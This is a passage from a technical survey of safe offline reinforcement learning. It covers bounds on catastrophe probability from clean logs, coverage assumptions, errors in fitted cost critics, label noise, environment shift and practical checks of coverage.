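All-policy coverage rules out such pairs of worlds by requiring the shortcut to be in the log. If no density ratio may exceed 10, at least one in ten logged decisions must be the shortcut, and in world B each of those decisions is a catastrophe. Wei and colleagues object to all-policy coverage for this reason.

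A method can be safe without data on the catastrophe if it assumes the worst about unlogged actions and the log covers at least one safe policy well. In the example, such a method treats the shortcut as catastrophic in both worlds and takes it at most 1% of the time. The resulting policy is safe in both worlds but loses nearly half the reward in world A. PEDI works this way in the finite tabular setting, and WSAC needs coverage only of its reference policy.

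Two more recent methods apply the same idea. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost critic so that its average estimate over unsafe and unlogged actions stays above a chosen level, but a single action can still have a low estimate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the log to compute a range for every transition probability, then blocks actions according to their worst-case probability of failing to reach the goal safely. The user has to know which states are unsafe, but not how likely each action is to lead to them. According to the same paper, a well-known alternative that falls back on the old policy wherever data are scarce is safe only if the old policy is safe.

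### When the log contains no catastrophes

For a policy that the log does cover, a clean log is informative. Let p be the probability that a tuple from the data distribution records a catastrophe. Since (1−γ)J_c(π) is the average of w^π·c over the data and no density ratio exceeds C^π,

(1−γ) J_c(π) ≤ C^π p

In words, the policy's catastrophe occupancy is at most C^π times the frequency of catastrophes in the data. If n independent tuples contain none, p is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, so

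J_c(π) ≤ 3 C^π / ( (1−γ) n )

For γ = 0.9 and C^π = 10, the right-hand side is 300/n, so 30,000 clean tuples are enough for a limit of 0.01. That is a tiny fraction of the number PDCA's theorem requires, because p is the only quantity to estimate. For the same reason, the bound holds simultaneously for every policy whose coefficient is at most 10, however the learner chose among them. It uses no value functions, so it doesn't require realizability or completeness. The bound weakens gradually if the data contain a few catastrophes. With five among the 30,000 tuples, the limit on p rises to 10.5/n and the bound on J_c rises to 0.035.

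Independence between tuples matters less here than in most of the theory. Suppose the log consists of independent runs of L steps, with at most one catastrophe each. If all n/L runs are clean, the probability of a catastrophe per run is at most 3L/n. Dividing by L gives 3/n per tuple, the same limit as for independent tuples. This argument fails for a single long run, because one lucky condition, such as a machine without a manufacturing defect, could have kept the whole run clean.

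Read in the other direction, the inequality shows how much danger the coverage assumptions require in the log. When taking more risk would earn more reward, the optimal policy usually uses up the whole allowance, so that J_c(π⋆) = τ. The data source must then produce catastrophes with a frequency of at least

p ≥ (1−γ) τ / C*

where C* is the coefficient of π⋆. With γ = 0.9, τ = 0.01 and C* = 10, that is one tuple in 10,000, or about 100 catastrophes in a million tuples. Covering only one optimal policy is therefore a much weaker requirement than covering every policy, but a source of data that never causes catastrophes can't meet it unless the optimal policy leaves its allowance unused. In world B above, the best policy takes the shortcut 1% of the time, so the clean log doesn't cover it.

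A log can also lack catastrophes because someone intervened to prevent them. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robots that a supervisor stops just before they hit an obstacle. The log contains no collisions, but it does contain states in which a collision is inevitable without intervention. A policy that enters these states can have a small density ratio everywhere, so the inequality gives a low bound. The bound is wrong for a robot without a supervisor because it assumes the interventions continue.

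PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, fills this gap with knowledge from outside the log. It handles datasets with few unsafe transitions (at most 100) or none. A large language model takes a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. PROCO checks that the function flags every known unsafe transition and a reasonable share of the safe data, and has the language model rewrite it if it doesn't. It then trains several models of the environment on the log, simulates short continuations from logged states, and keeps those that become unsafe. From these it learns to identify states from which a violation is unavoidable.

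In tests on simulated robots with safe-only data, Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to existing algorithms improved safety performance by more than 400%. They also prove that the method identifies every doomed state if the set of learned models includes the true transition for every state and action. For unlogged actions, that condition can't be checked from the log, for the same reason that world A can't be distinguished from world B.

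### Small errors in a fitted cost

Function approximation adds an error that more data doesn't remove. In the evaluation bound of Le and colleagues, suppose that γ is 0.9, the coverage coefficient β is 10, and the function class has an inherent Bellman error of only 0.001. With unlimited data and iterations, the permitted error in J_c is still

( √0.9 / 0.1^{3/2} ) · √10 · 2 · 0.001 ≈ 0.19

This is 19 times a threshold of 0.01. To reduce it to 0.005, the Bellman error would have to be below 0.00003.

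A sharper argument gives a smaller bound on the error in J_c, but the bound is still too large. The error in J_c is the average Bellman error over the policy's occupancy, divided by (1−γ). If the root mean square of the Bellman error over the data is 0.001 and no density ratio exceeds 10, the average over the occupancy is at most √10 × 0.001, and the error in J_c is at most 0.032. WSAC's theorem has a term of the same form when the function class doesn't quite contain the value functions. In both cases, an error that would hardly matter for a reward between 0 and 10 exceeds the whole allowance for catastrophes.

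The bounds are this large because critics with the same root mean square Bellman error, 0.001, can misestimate J_c by very different amounts. If a critic misses a cost of 1 at one in a million of the policy's state-action pairs, its estimate of J_c is wrong by only 0.00001. The estimate is wrong by 0.01, which is equal to the threshold, if the Bellman error is instead 0.001 in the same direction at every pair.

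Regression can also average out a rare cost. Suppose one logged tuple in 10,000 has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.0001, so a low training error is little evidence that the critic predicts the rare cost. If the function class can't separate the dangerous action from 9,999 similar harmless ones, the best fit assigns all of them an immediate cost of 0.0001. A policy that always picks the dangerous action then has an estimated immediate cost of 0.0001, but its true immediate cost is 1.

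*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic are tolerable as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but underestimating the cost may lead to an unsafe policy. The paper therefore takes an upper estimate from several cost critics, much as Wu, Tang and colleagues do. However, critics trained on the same near-zero costs may all give similar estimates that are too low.

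*MARVEL* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that most state-action pairs in offline safety datasets have zero cost, and that cost critics trained on such data predicted extremely low costs for most logged pairs. For logged pairs, the correlation between the critics' ranking and the true ranking (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) was 0.17 on BallCircle and −0.43 on CarRun. Sparse costs aren't the only explanation, because the critics came from CPQ, which deliberately raises the cost of unlogged actions. Re-evaluating the policy on the same log, with a method based on fitted Q evaluation, raised the correlations to 0.83 and 0.49, so the data contained much of the information that the original training had failed to extract.

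Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, found a similar problem in simulated highway driving. Each unsafe trajectory had a cost of 1 at its first unsafe step and 0 elsewhere. A critic trained on these costs predicted almost no cost even when the car was dangerously close to others. To fix this, they first train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether a trajectory will end in a violation. They then use the increase in this prediction at each step as that step's cost, and add a correction at the end to keep the total unchanged.

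This reduced violations about fivefold on highway driving and a robot-arm task. The theorem behind it, that the new costs leave the set of allowed policies unchanged, holds for undiscounted totals, but when γ is below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step raises J_c. Gelo and colleagues also caution that the network learns which situations tend to precede violations, not which actions cause them.

### Faster rates for small costs

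The usual bounds don't account for the low variance of rare events. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of at most p, so its frequency in a log varies little when p is small. If an action never fails in the log, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the cost, requires about 15,000 appearances of that action to show at 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1%. The exact calculation requires 299.

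*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) brought this advantage to offline reinforcement learning, by learning the whole distribution of a policy's total cost instead of only its average. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, obtained it with a simpler change. They run fitted Q iteration with the log-loss in place of the squared error. For a prediction y and a target z, both between 0 and 1, the log-loss is

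z log(1/y) + (1−z) log( 1/(1−y) )

If the target is 1, lowering the prediction from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the log-loss but hardly changes the squared error. The log-loss therefore heavily penalizes predicting almost no risk where a catastrophe occurred.

Their theorem assumes that no run has a total cost above 1, as with a catastrophe that costs 1 once. Let v⋆ be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. With enough iterations, the learned policy's cost exceeds v⋆ by at most the order of

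( 1/(1−γ)² ) · ( √( v⋆ C log(|F|/δ) / n ) + C log(|F|/δ) / ( (1−γ)² n ) )

If v⋆ is 0, only the second term remains, and it shrinks as 1/n. At γ = 0.9, reducing it to 0.005 takes 2 million × C log(|F|/δ) tuples. If v⋆ is 0.01, reducing the first term to 0.005 takes 4 million times the same factor, C log(|F|/δ). Replacing v⋆ with 1 gives the ordinary rate, and the first term would then take 400 million times that factor.

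*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the full 1/n rate applies only when the optimal cost is of order 1/n or less. A fixed threshold of 0.01 doesn't meet this condition when the log is large, so the benefit that remains comes from the factor v⋆ under the square root, which reduces the data needed a hundredfold.

The algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues minimises cost and has no separate reward, so their result doesn't solve the constrained problem. The result also requires completeness, as well as data that cover every state-action distribution some policy can produce. A log without the dangerous action doesn't meet the coverage requirement, and no loss function can recover a cost missing from the log.

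### Wrong labels

Every bound on a catastrophe's probability assumes that the cost function identifies catastrophes correctly. If annotators miss a random half of them, the true J_c is twice the labelled one. If they miss a particular kind entirely, the labelled cost doesn't measure how often that kind occurs.

False alarms also cause problems when the threshold is small. If labels wrongly assign a cost of 1 to one harmless step in 1,000, then at γ = 0.9 this adds about 0.01 to the J_c of every policy. Even a perfectly safe policy then appears to use the whole allowance, so a learner would find no policy clearly within the limit.

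Gelo and colleagues tested two kinds of label error: moving the recorded time of the violation by up to 15 steps, and swapping the safe and unsafe labels of 20% of the trajectories. Violations rose less with their redistributed costs than with the raw labels or a classifier. These results show that training can still work with noisy labels, but a formal limit of 0.01 can't be guaranteed when 20% of the labels are wrong.

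### A changed environment

The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities are the same after deployment as when the log was collected. If one step in 1,000 leads to a new kind of catastrophe after deployment, this can raise J_c by as much as 0.009 at γ = 0.9, which is 90% of a 0.01 threshold. Such a rare transition would be hard to notice in ordinary operation.

One response is to require the cost limit to hold for every environment in a chosen set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) find in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that a popular class of iterative methods fails on this problem, even though those methods work for robust learning and for constrained learning separately. The environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost, so learning from the single signal r − λc no longer works as before. The designer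 also has to choose the set, and the guarantee doesn't cover environments outside it.

The log can be misleading even if the environment stays the same. For example, a driver may overtake only when the road ahead looks clear, but the log doesn't record visibility. Overtaking then appears common and harmless, so the log seems to cover a policy that overtakes often. But that policy will also overtake when the driver wouldn't have, and the recorded outcomes don't apply to those cases.

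### Checking coverage

Several theorems, including that of Ko and colleagues, need an upper bound on C*, which the log doesn't reveal. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests three practical checks of coverage:

- Train a classifier to tell logged state-action pairs from those that the candidate policy visits in a learned model of the environment. If it succeeds easily, coverage is poor.
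- Compute the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted tuples that the reweighted log is worth. If 10,000 tuples are worth only 500, the mean squared density ratio is about 20.
- For linear models, compute leverage scores, which measure how strongly an estimate depends on a single tuple. Many scores close to 1 indicate directions in which the data are too thin.

The first two checks measure average coverage, so they can miss the rare pairs that matter for a catastrophe. Suppose a policy behaves like the logging policy except that 1% of its occupancy falls on a catastrophic pair, which makes up one in 100,000 tuples of the data distribution. The density ratio there is 1,000, and at γ = 0.9 the policy has J_c = 0.1. A log of 30,000 tuples has a 74% chance of not containing the pair. In that case, every density ratio in the log is about 0.99, so the effective sample size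 is almost 30,000 and coverage looks perfect. Even the best classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time. A user who concluded that C^π was below 10 would calculate a limit of 0.01 on J_c, a tenth of the true value.
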